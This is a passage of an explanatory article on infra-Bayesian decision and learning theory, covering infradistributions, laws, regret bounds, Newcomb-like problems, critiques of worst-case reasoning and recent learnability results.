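The mistake comes from forgetting the tails branch. The original plan was a hedge. Copy would have paid well if the coin had shown tails, so the agent could afford a poor result under Copy when it showed heads. To stay consistent, the agent has to remember what its plan would have earned in the history that did not occur. Weighted by probability, this is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under Reverse. It adds these amounts to what it can still earn:

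| Response to heads | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned to. Decision theorists call this property dynamic consistency.

As adamShimi (2021) explains in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, the agent also has to keep track of how well each distribution predicted the observation. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a 50% chance and another gave it 1%. If the agent updates both and rescales each to a total of 1, it loses track of the fact that the first predicted fifty times better. So it leaves them unscaled, with total weights of 0.5 and 0.01. On their own, these weights would lead a worst-case reasoner to concentrate on the distribution that had just predicted badly, because rewards multiplied by 0.01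 look tiny. The remembered value corrects this, because that distribution has 99% of its weight in histories that did not occur.

One reader objected that once the coin has shown heads, the agent has no reason to follow a plan it made earlier. Kosoy replied that the same objection could apply to Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to past ones. She added that regret bounds measure an agent's performance from the standpoint of its prior, so an algorithm built to satisfy them should stay consistent with that prior. This gives someone who wants regret bounds a good reason to keep to the plan, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities matter.

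### Infradistributions

An infradistribution is a generalised credal set that has room for these weights and remembered values. Its members are pairs (m, b). The measure m is a probability distribution multiplied by some weight, so its total needn't be 1. The offset b is a number, which stands for value from histories that did not occur. If f gives the reward for each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the infradistribution H assigns it the value

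E_H(f) = min over (m, b) in H of [m(f) + b]

where m(f) is the sum of the rewards weighted by m. The set must be closed and convex, and the agent rescales it so that a certain reward of 0 has value 0 and a certain reward of 1 has value 1. In an ordinary credal set, every weight is 1 and every offset is 0. (The full definition also lets m have negative parts if b is large enough to cover them, which simplifies the proofs.)

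Kosoy prefers another description, which she finds more elegant. A probability distribution can be treated as a rule that assigns each reward function its expected value. This rule is linear, so the value of two tickets together is the sum of their separate values. An infradistribution is a similar rule, but apart from some technical conditions it only has to be monotone and concave. Monotone means that raising rewards never lowers the value, and concave means that a mixture of two reward functions is worth at least as much as the average of their values. In the coin example, half of a heads ticket plus half of a tails ticket pays 50 cents for certain, while the average of the two prices is 35 cents. A theorem called Legendre–Fenchel duality shows that the two descriptions are equivalent, so every set of pairs gives such a rule and every such rule comes from a set of pairs.

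The update rule is easiest to write in terms of values. Suppose the agent observes an event E, and let g be the reward its plan would have earned outside E. Then

E_{H|E}(f) = [E_H(f on E, g elsewhere) − E_H(0 on E, g elsewhere)] / [E_H(1 on E, g elsewhere) − E_H(0 on E, g elsewhere)]

In the game, the denominator is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. After the coin shows heads, saying "tails" has a value of (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5, and saying "heads" has a value of (0.3 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.1. If H is a single probability distribution, g cancels out and the formula becomes ordinary conditional expectation. Otherwise g generally remains, so an infra-Bayesian's updated beliefs, unlike a Bayesian's, depend on its utility function and on what it would have done in other histories.

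Much of this predates infra-Bayesianism. Maximin over a set of priors comes from *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989), which derives it from axioms about preferences. One axiom is that an agent who prefers f to g still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with an option whose payoff is certain. Another is a taste for hedging, so an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms acts as if applying maximin to a convex set of priors, and the preferences determine the set. In 1993 Gilboa and Schmeidler published an update rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one, stated in terms of preferences between acts. Kosoy had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability, the general name for such theories, when she started. She sees the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism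 as its connection to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts repeatedly and learns from the results.

### Laws and regret

That connection requires hypotheses about environments that respond to the agent. In infra-Bayesianism, such a hypothesis is a law. A law Λ takes a policy π and returns a credal set over complete histories. To build one, start with a set of environments and let π interact with each of them. Every environment produces a probability distribution over histories, and Λ(π) is the smallest credal set that contains them all. (Laws can also return infradistributions.) The value of a policy under a law is its worst-case expected reward:

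V(π, Λ, T) = min over P in Λ(π) of the expected total reward over T steps

Regret then has the same form as before, with a law in place of an environment:

Reg(π, Λ, T) = max_π′ V(π′, Λ, T) − V(π, Λ, T)

An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior ζ over laws, and its infra-Bayesian regret is the average Σ ζ(Λ) · Reg(π, Λ, T). If every law contains only one environment, this is ordinary Bayesian regret.

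The benefit is that the true environment no longer has to be a hypothesis. It only has to belong to one of the sets. As Kosoy explained to Filan, this is enough to guarantee the agent the corresponding expected utility. In symbols, for every environment μ in the set behind Λ,

V(π, μ, T) ≥ max_π′ V(π′, Λ, T) − Reg(π, Λ, T)

This deals with the alternating lamp, where a policy of pressing left until the pattern broke had very low regret in every bandit but could lose a point on every press. Suppose we add a law that fixes the scores and lets the lamp do anything. Murphy makes the lamp alternate forever, so the policy loses T points, while always pressing right loses none. The policy's regret under the law is therefore T, so requiring low regret now rules it out without anyone having to anticipate the lamp's pattern.

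The guarantee covers more worlds but is weaker in each. Infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent with someone who knows only the law, not the true environment. If the coin's chance of heads is really 0.7, someone who knew this would gain 40 cents per flip on average. An agent that always refuses to bet gains nothing, yet it has zero regret under the law that allows any chance from 0.4 to 0.7.

Laws don't remove traps either, so which classes of laws an agent can learn is still a separate question.

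### Newcomb's problem

A world that contains a predictor of the agent is especially hard for the agent to model. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or just the opaque one. The predictor, Omega, has already predicted the choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box.

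Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already there or not and taking both always adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect after learning that it was taken, and it recommends taking only one. Philosophers usually allow the predictor some error. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Newcomb's Problem* use an accuracy of 99%, at which people who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000.

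A perfect predictor such as Omega is hard to represent in learning theory, because an environment specifies how observations depend on the actions taken so far, not on the agent's policy. Kosoy treats Omega's prediction as something the agent has Knightian uncertainty about. The law contains one branch where Omega predicted that the agent would take one box and another where it predicted both, and Murphy chooses between them.

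This is not enough by itself. If the agent takes one box, Murphy makes that box empty and the agent gets nothing. If it takes both, it gets at least $1,000. An agent using plain maximin would therefore take both boxes.

The missing ingredient is that Omega is never wrong. To express this, the law treats any action that contradicts the prediction as impossible. The minimum over an empty set of possibilities is infinite by convention, so Murphy never picks a branch that ends in a contradiction:

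| Policy | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | impossible (+∞) | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | impossible (+∞) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Kosoy first introduced the infinite value as an ad hoc device, by having the agent believe that a wrong prediction would send it to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward. The agent never observes a wrong prediction, so nothing it sees can refute this belief. She and Appel later found that empty sets could replace Nirvana.

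Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) uses a further refinement, in which probabilities can add up to less than 1 and the missing part is treated as the probability of a contradiction. Gelb also considers an agent that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly. If the agent's hypothesis class includes this law, the agent must converge to taking one box to achieve low regret, even if nobody tells it that it is playing against a predictor.

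An infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an evidential decision theorist in Newcomb's problem, but a different one in counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays averages 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and one that refuses averages nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, whereas agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse once the coin has landed on heads, because by then paying only loses money.

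Updateless decision theory was designed to give this answer, by choosing the policy that looks best before the agent observes anything. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) asked why one shouldn't simply combine updateless decision theory with ordinary Bayesianism. The main reply was that a Bayesian still needs the true world to be among its hypotheses, an assumption called realizability. Kosoy also argues that nobody had given updateless decision theory a complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism.

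The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and Omega fills the big box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take just that box. Even if the agent would do so, Murphy can choose the branch where Omega wrongly predicted that it would take both. The big box is then empty, so the agent never faces a full one and nothing contradicts the false prediction. The agent therefore expects an empty box whatever its policy, and sees no reason to prefer the policy that would in fact earn $1,000,000.

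Gelb's condition for avoiding this failure is pseudocausality, which does not hold when a worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. She states a theorem that, when the condition holds, policies optimal for the law in the limit of a very patient agent are also optimal for the original problem. A little noise also helps. If Omega fills the box 1% of the time regardless of its prediction, the agent can expose a false prediction whenever this happens, and the chance that a false prediction goes unexposed for 500 rounds is below 1%. Kosoy has suggested adding noise to the agent's own actions for the same purpose, but finds this "a little hacky". She isn't sure whether a good decision theory should have to solve the noiseless version.

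### Is worst-case reasoning too pessimistic?

People new to infra-Bayesianism often object to maximin. In the worst case, you have a stroke in the next few seconds, but it would be unreasonable to plan a day around that. Human risk aversion is also much milder than literal worst-case reasoning.

Part of the answer is that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't consider everything that could conceivably happen. It has a prior over laws, and each law limits what Murphy can do. One law might put the chance of a stroke in the next minute below one in a million, and Murphy must respect this. The agent takes the worst case within each law and then averages over the laws:

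value of π = Σ ζ(Λ) · V(π, Λ, T)

Laws that leave Murphy completely free have little effect on which policy the agent chooses. Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to a law under which a game works normally and 5% to one under which anything might happen, including a meteor strike that destroys everything. Every policy has a value of 0 under the second law. Each policy's total value is then 0.95 times its value in the normal game, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

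The laws in between cause trouble because the agent can reduce the harm by behaving strangely. One reader imagined a hidden adversary that can do more damage when there is more usable energy, which would give the agent a reason to destroy energy. Suppose that acting normally is worth 1 in a normal world and 0 if the adversary exists, while burning energy is worth 0.2 in a normal world and 0.5 if the adversary exists. The agent burns energy only if it gives the adversary a probability above about 62%. At 1%, it acts normally, because that is worth 0.99 and burning energy is worth 0.203. Whether an infra-Bayesian agent behaves sensibly therefore depends on its prior, as it does for a Bayesian. This answers the objection that maximin always produces paranoia, but designers still have to find a prior that avoids it.

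The agent's guarantee can also improve as it learns. Suppose someone flips the coin many times and offers the same bet on heads before each flip. Besides the law that allows any chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7 on every flip, the agent has a second law that allows only 0.6 to 0.7. Under the second law, betting on heads earns at least 20 cents per flip on average, so an agent that always refused would have a regret of 20 cents per flip. To keep its regret low under both laws, the agent has to watch the results, bet on heads if they look good enough, and stop if it starts losing. If the second law is true, the agent ends up earning nearly what that law guarantees. Ingrid could use the same approach to find out whether Omega was choosing its questions at random.

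This reply works only if the agent's class includes a true, narrower law that the agent can learn to exploit. An agent with just the broad law would refuse forever, even after a million flips with 70% heads. The form of the law also matters, because past flips are informative if Murphy must choose one bias at the start and keep it, but not if he can choose a new bias for every flip. The task of infra-Bayesian learning theory is to find rich classes of laws that agents can learn efficiently.

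None of this establishes that maximin is the right rule to apply within a law. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper in economic theory, shows how much the rule adds by separating choices that are better under every prior in a set from those that are better only by the maximin standard. In our coin example, the priors disagree about whether to bet on heads, so the agent needs maximin to choose.

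Kosoy argues for assuming the worst case mainly because she wants guarantees. If the true environment belongs to the law, the worst case is a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. Assuming the best case would give no such bound.

Minimax regret is an established and less pessimistic alternative. It selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. If the only choice is whether to bet on heads, betting falls at most 20 cents short (when p = 0.4) and refusing falls up to 40 cents short (when p = 0.7), so this rule bets. In a reply under Gelb's post on Newcomb's problem, Kosoy wrote that minimax regret works poorly with learning, because the amount of data it needs becomes unmanageable once actions affect future states. She has also argued that it reduces to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function.

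Kosoy has also described a theorem, unpublished at the time, that almost any graded series of demands on a policy is equivalent to maximin for some law. If so, maximin is more a general format for stating guarantees than a pessimistic attitude. This generality also weakens the claim that a law describes the world, since a flexible enough set could simply encode how cautious its designer wants the agent to be. This worry can be answered for ordinary credal sets, because the true distribution either belongs to the set or doesn't. Kosoy suggests reading other infradistributions as fuzzy sets, to which a distribution can belong to some degree, with the guarantee weakening as that degree falls.

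She also conjectures that maximin has an axiomatic basis, like the one von Neumann and Morgenstern gave for expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is a precedent, but it takes the preference for hedging as an axiom, which someone who finds maximin too pessimistic can reject. A more convincing basis would have to derive the pessimism from something critics of maximin already accept, such as the need to learn in a world too complex to model. Kosoy has not yet proved such a result.

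## What has infra-Bayesian learning theory achieved?

In February 2023 David Matolcsi, whom Kosoy had mentored, published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism. When he first saw the long posts full of formulas, he assumed they solved a large part of the problem of acting in a world too complex to model. He came to think they contained surprisingly few results, though he added that the questions were hard and only about two people had worked on them for a few years. Kosoy has since written two papers on the subject and a third with Appel, and a separate group has programmed a small infra-Bayesian agent.

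Most results as of 2023 were about learnability. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the technical companion to his review, Matolcsi proves that an agent can learn any class of infra-bandits. These are laws in which the credal set of observations depends only on the agent's latest action, as with the coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7 on every flip. The agent plays whichever action has the best average so far and tries the others less and less often.

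This works even against Murphy. Suppose the best action guarantees 0.4 points per round under the true law. Murphy can't push that action's long-run average below 0.4, so the agent prefers another action only while that action has a higher average. If Murphy then makes the other action score badly, its average falls and the agent switches back.

Kosoy had also proved learnability for laws with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does. But classical theory already provides some of these guarantees.

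### What classical algorithms already guarantee

Theorists have long studied adversarial bandits, problems in which the reward of each option, or arm, can change in any way from round to round. Exp3, a standard algorithm for them, picks arms at random, favoring those that have done well. With K arms and N rounds, such algorithms can keep the agent's expected total reward within about √(KN) of the best single arm's total.

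This also limits infra-Bayesian regret. If the true law promises at least v points per round from some arm, then always playing that arm earns at least N·v on average. So, up to constants and logarithms,

agent's expected reward ≥ best single arm's reward − √(KN) ≥ N·v − √(KN)

The agent doesn't need a credal set or even a list of laws for this. Kosoy accepts the point and leaves problems with few arms to the adversarial algorithms.

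One can extend the method to longer tasks by dividing time into episodes that don't affect each other and treating each whole policy as an arm. But the number of policies grows very fast with the length of an episode. The box with two buttons and a lamp has 32 deterministic policies for two presses and 2^21, or about two million, for three. The agent would need millions of three-press episodes before √(KN) became small compared with N. Kosoy replies to people who cite Exp3 that it reduces the problem to blind trial and error, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent should exploit regularities in the world. To show that it does, she needs regret bounds that depend on the complexity of the laws instead of the number of policies.

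### Infinitely many arms

Kosoy (2024) proves bounds of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. One of her examples is a simplified city that sets its traffic lights once a day. Residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes at separate junctions. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema trips depends unpredictably on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves.

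An ordinary stochastic bandit algorithm assumes that each setting of the lights has a fixed average result, which is false here. Adversarial algorithms don't help, because there are infinitely many settings and drivers might change their behaviour abruptly when a red light gets slightly longer. An infra-Bayesian law can fix the two averages and leave the division of trips to Murphy. In this toy city, one of the settings with the best worst-case result gives both junctions the same timings, because then it doesn't matter where the residents go. The agent still has to learn how much green light the third road should get.

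Her theorem covers linear families of laws. Each law must consist of linear equations about the average outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 600", and the coefficients must depend linearly on a limited number of unknown parameters. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply.

Her algorithm, IUCB, adapts a classical method called upper confidence bounds. It keeps a set of laws that still fit the data and picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It then keeps playing the best arm for that law until the average outcome rules out a good part of the remaining set, and picks again. This optimism is safe because the agent gets at least the guaranteed reward if the average outcome fits the chosen law, even if that law is false, and otherwise learns that the law is wrong.

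The resulting regret over N rounds is at most

Õ(R · S^(−1) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + C · D_Z²)

D_Z is the dimension of the family of laws, and D_W is the number of independent equations in each law. C is the range of the reward, and R depends on the scale of the parameters. S measures the angle at which the equations cut the boundary of the possible outcomes, and a very shallow angle makes the bound worse. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound because the agent only plays arms that are best under some law.

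In some problems the regret grows only about as fast as a power of log N. This happens when there is a definite gap between the outcomes that different laws allow, so the agent can't keep mistaking a bad law for a good one. Even some repeated games with finitely many moves have such a gap, and for these the thesis improves on the standard bound for Exp3, which grows with √N.

Requiring laws to be equations is a serious restriction. It excludes the coin with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7, if the flip is all the agent sees, because that law is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy reports that simple examples with inequalities often have poor regret bounds. The thesis also covers only bandits, where nothing carries over between rounds except what Murphy chooses to remember, and it leaves open how much computation the method needs.

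### A measure of how hard a class is to learn

A proof that an agent can learn one family of laws doesn't show which other families it can learn. For ordinary models, Dylan Foster and colleagues answered this question in 2021 with the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which measures how much reward an agent must give up to find out which model is true.

Let f^M(a) be the expected reward of decision a under model M, and let B be the agent's current estimate of the world. The agent picks a probability distribution p over decisions. In one version, the coefficient is

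dec_ε(H, B) = min_p max_M [max_a f^M(a) − average of f^M(a) under p]

where M ranges over the models in H that are nearly indistinguishable from B under p. This means that the average squared distance between their predictions is at most ε². The distance is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. A small DEC means that the agent can always find decisions that either earn nearly the best reward or provide evidence against the models under which they don't.

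In the lamp example, the squared distance between Box L and Box R is 0.2 whichever button the agent presses. If B is Box L and ε² is below 0.2, the agent can press left and lose nothing, because its presses would soon expose Box R. In the password game, each attempt at a 20-bit password counts as one decision, and B is the estimate that no password works. However the agent spreads its attempts, there is at least one password that it tries with a probability of at most 2^(−20). If that password is the right one, the world looks almost exactly like B and the agent misses nearly all the reward. The DEC therefore stays close to 1 until ε² drops below about one in a million. Since ε² shrinks roughly as one over the number of attempts, this takes about a million attempts or more, which is consistent with how hard a 20-bit password is to guess.

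Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the DEC to laws. They replace the distance between two distributions with a one-way distance between credal sets,

D(B → M) = max over P in B of min over Q in M of D(P, Q)

The distance is zero when M allows everything that B allows. The estimate "heads has a 50% chance" is at distance zero from the law that allows 40% to 70%, because a coin obeying that law could have a 50% chance of heads. They also compare the reward M guarantees with the reward B predicts, and soften the cutoff so that a law at twice the permitted squared distance still counts at half its weight. They call the result the fuzzy DEC.

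Their algorithm re-estimates the world after every decision and then chooses p to make the fuzzy DEC as small as possible. Its regret under any law in the class is at most

2T · dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total error of the estimates, α limits how much they overstate the reward, and δ is a small permitted probability of failure. Accurate estimates can't overstate the reward by much for ordinary models, but they can for laws. If a law sets an arm's minimum reward at 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the law but still too high.

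To control both quantities, Appel and Kosoy designed an estimator that works like a prediction market. Every law has a bettor who makes money when the market's estimate violates that law. Another bettor makes money when the estimate is too optimistic about reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the estimates kept violating a true law, that law's bettor would end up with more than the total wealth, which is impossible. This gives β = ln(2|H|/δ) for a finite class. With a million laws and δ at 1%, β is only about 19, although the algorithm must still update a million bettors after every decision.

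An algorithm can learn a class with regret that grows as T to some power below 1 if the class's fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. No algorithm can do this if the fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The exact rates are known less precisely than for ordinary models. For example, when the fuzzy DEC shrinks as √ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

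Applied to the linear families from Kosoy's thesis, the new method replaces D_Z² with D_Z, which makes the bound about ten times smaller for a ten-dimensional family. Appel and Kosoy also go beyond bandits to robust Markov decision processes. In these, the agent moves between finitely many visible states, and Murphy picks each next state and reward from a set of allowed distributions. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove a regret bound of

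Õ(√(H² · S³ · A · T))

Treating policies as arms can't produce this kind of bound, which depends on the number of states and actions rather than the number of policies. The best earlier bound for this problem grew as T^(2/3). The new one grows more slowly with T but faster with S. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards on the same scale, it is better once T exceeds S^7 · A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

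The algorithm is also too slow to be practical, and whether a fast one can achieve a similar bound is an open question. A fast method exists for agents that can see the adversary's moves, but real agents usually can't see what caused an outcome. The theorem doesn't cover traps that last longer than one episode, because every episode starts afresh.

### Predictions that allow several answers

An agent can also use a law just to make predictions. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies the simplest case, where a hypothesis lists the possible answers without assigning them probabilities. For example, a program learning Python's grammar might learn that a file starting with "2=" must continue with another "=", while many symbols can follow "2==".

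The learner predicts a set of answers α for each question x. If h(x) is the set that the true hypothesis allows and y is the answer that occurs, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h(x)

The learner makes a mistake if its prediction leaves out the answer that occurs or includes an answer that the true hypothesis rules out. Without the second condition, the learner could avoid mistakes by always predicting that anything might happen.

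In the classical version, where every question has one right answer, either some learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes however long it runs, or an adversary can force mistakes forever at a constant rate. Which case holds depends on the hypothesis class's Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes in a row that an adversary can force while keeping its answers consistent with some hypothesis. Kosoy proves that ambiguity adds a third possibility, in which the number of mistakes over N questions grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors.

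Her example of this has infinitely many yes-or-no questions. The answer to one of them is always "yes", but the learner doesn't know which one, and the others can be answered either way. The learner can't distinguish the question that must be "yes" from one that has been "yes" so far. One strategy for N rounds is to predict "yes or no" the first √N times a question comes up, then switch to "yes" if every answer has been "yes". The special question causes at most √N mistakes before the switch. Any other question can cause one mistake, but only after coming up √N times, so the other questions cause at most √N mistakes in total. Over 10,000 rounds, this strategy makes at most 200 mistakes, and by Kosoy's theorem no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer than 100.

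Two dimensions determine which case applies:

| Ambiguous Littlestone dimension | Littlestone dimension, treating each set as one answer | Mistakes after N rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | At most a constant |
| Infinite | Finite | About √N |
| Infinite | Infinite | N |

The ambiguous dimension, which Kosoy defines with a more complicated tree of questions and answers, gives the exact optimal number of mistakes in the constant case. Even then, with a thousand hypotheses, a classical learner makes at most about 10 mistakes, while an ambiguous one may make up to 999.

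The same three cases occur in "apple tasting", an older problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only if it takes a bite. Kosoy explains the coincidence by translating every apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same best mistake bound. In both problems, the learner gets no feedback on some of its errors. In the ambiguous problem, this is because it may never find out that an answer it allowed was impossible.

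The theory still assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, meaning that the hypothesis allows every answer that occurs. Kosoy tried to drop this assumption and found that the classical methods don't seem to work. The learner also doesn't choose actions or earn rewards, so the results don't directly cover regret.

### A small agent in code

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) described the first working infra-Bayesian agent. An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many pairs of a measure and an offset, but the program stores only the corner points, just as one can store a polygon by its corners. Updating maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. To act, the agent computes the worst-case value of each policy on a short list and follows the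 one whose worst-case value is highest.

The researchers first gave the agent a single pair containing an ordinary Bayesian agent's prior. The two agents behaved identically in four two-armed bandit problems, as the theory predicts.

Next they tested the agents on two arms whose chances of paying out could change every round, within 30% to 70% for arm 1 and 40% to 80% for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points per round. Compared with someone who knows the true chances, it loses at most 0.3 points per round (when arm 1 pays 70% of the time and arm 2 pays 40%), whereas an agent that always chose arm 1 could lose 0.5. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of chances, which led some of them to favour arm 1. Aryal and colleagues point out that a uniform prior would also have favoured arm 2. Neither kind of agent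 learns anything in this test, so regret grows in proportion to time.

In the last bandit test, the agent could learn. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether its world is risky, while each Bayesian agent starts with a fixed probability. The table shows total regret for the infra-Bayesian agent and for Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward:

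| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a very wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. When the world is almost always safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's, because it keeps avoiding the better arm.

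The choice of priors matters a lot here. Judging by the regret figures, the trap loses about 10 points per pull on average, while the better arm's advantage is only 0.4 points. A Bayesian agent that had learned which arm was better would therefore still avoid that arm if it gave the risky world a probability above about 4%. The researchers tested priors of 1% and 99%. An agent that started at 50% would also have been cautious, so the experiment mainly shows the danger of being nearly certain of a false belief.

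They also ran Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking only the opaque box earns 10q dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10q, so taking one box is better when q is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can learn to take one box through repeated play.

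All the tests involve two basic choices and very few hypotheses, and nothing the agent does changes the state of the world. The program shows that the definitions are concrete enough to implement. It doesn't use the algorithms from the 2024 and 2025 papers, so it provides no evidence about how they perform.

### Does low regret rule out foolish behaviour?

Matolcsi's most technical criticism is that an agent can satisfy an infra-Bayesian regret bound and still act foolishly. An example is the policy that presses left, losing 1 point per press, for as long as the lamp alternates between on and off. When the lamp had no effect on the score, a law that let Murphy control the lamp was enough to rule this policy out. But if a lit lamp also loses the agent 3 points, Murphy does the most harm by keeping it lit all the time, for a loss of 3 points per press. Alternating it to trick the agent into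 pressing left causes an average loss of only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The policy therefore has almost no regret under this law, because its worst case is nearly as good as any other policy's. In a world where the lamp does alternate, the policy still wastes a point on every press.

A more detailed law fixes this. If the agent also considers the law "the lamp is dark on every second press", the best policy guarantees a loss of no more than 1.5 points per press, while the foolish one can lose 2.5. The law doesn't have to describe the lamp completely. For example, the earlier lamp lights unless the press number is divisible by a square greater than 1, and a policy might press left for as long as it sees this pattern. Suppose the agent also considers the law "the lamp is dark on every press divisible by 4 or 9", which leaves all other presses unrestricted. Murphy could light the lamp on two thirds of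 presses, for a loss of 2 points per press. But he can do more damage by following the true pattern. This lights the lamp on only about 61% of presses, but the agent then also presses left, which brings the total loss to about 2.8 points per press. An agent with low regret under this law can't have this weakness.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* presents this protection as the real improvement over classical theory. Matolcsi still called the general guarantees "pretty weak", because somebody has to find a class of laws detailed enough to exclude foolish policies in the real world and small enough for an agent to use.

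He illustrates what happens otherwise with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough good things happen that none of its laws explain, Murphy seems to be passing up chances to do harm. The agent's regret bound then barely restricts what it does, and it might touch the stove again.

Kosoy replied that an agent has to explore, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. When Matolcsi objected that this agent had already burned itself many times, she agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove. But she expected a natural algorithm to pick a law that fits the evidence and follow a good policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if doing so was a good policy under some plausible law. IUCB, which she published the following year, chooses its actions this way, but the theorem about it is only a regret bound.

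She also proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent should converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. She soon withdrew it, because two laws can both be true of the same world while no single policy is optimal for both. In the end, she tentatively suggested that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, since it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit.

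Another possible remedy is a law that limits how bad unexplained events can be on average, so the agent isn't surprised when they go fairly well. Matolcsi found that such a law is hard to state. If it sets a limit for every hundred rounds, a world with longer and longer runs of bad luck will eventually break it, even if the overall average is fine. If it sets a limit for the agent's whole life, the hypothesis changes with the agent's lifespan, and the definition of learnability no longer works.

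Kosoy was more optimistic about finding a rich class of hypotheses that a computer can handle. She argued that a version of the Solomonoff prior restricted to fast programs would almost work, and that it fails only because of facts about computational complexity that seem rather accidental. She also took the success of deep learning, where simple algorithms do well in many domains, as a sign that such a prior exists. The papers from 2024 and 2025 answer the complaint that infra-Bayesianism had few results, and they give explicit rates and algorithms rather than just showing learnability. But their results are for linear families and small tables of states, which are much narrower than the class of laws Matolcsi was asking for.

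More broadly, Matolcsi doubted that any theory of ideal agents would help with real ones. He compared the first AI able to overpower humanity to Napoleon, who had goals and changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but only loosely approximated an ideal agent. Matolcsi doubted that knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decision-making would have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements or his schoolteacher raise a more peaceful man. Better regret bounds can't settle the question, because it depends on how closely real AI systems resemble the agents in the theorems.

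## How does infra-Bayesian physicalism place the agent inside the universe?

In all these theorems, the agent is outside the world it acts on. Its hypotheses, including infra-Bayesian laws, describe only how its observations depend on its actions. A theory in physics describes fields or particles and doesn't mention any particular observer. To use it as a hypothesis, the agent also needs a bridge rule, which locates the agent's body in the universe, translates the state of the matter there into camera pixels, and translates the agent's decisions into signals to its motors. This rule is long and messy, even though the laws of physics may fit in a few lines.

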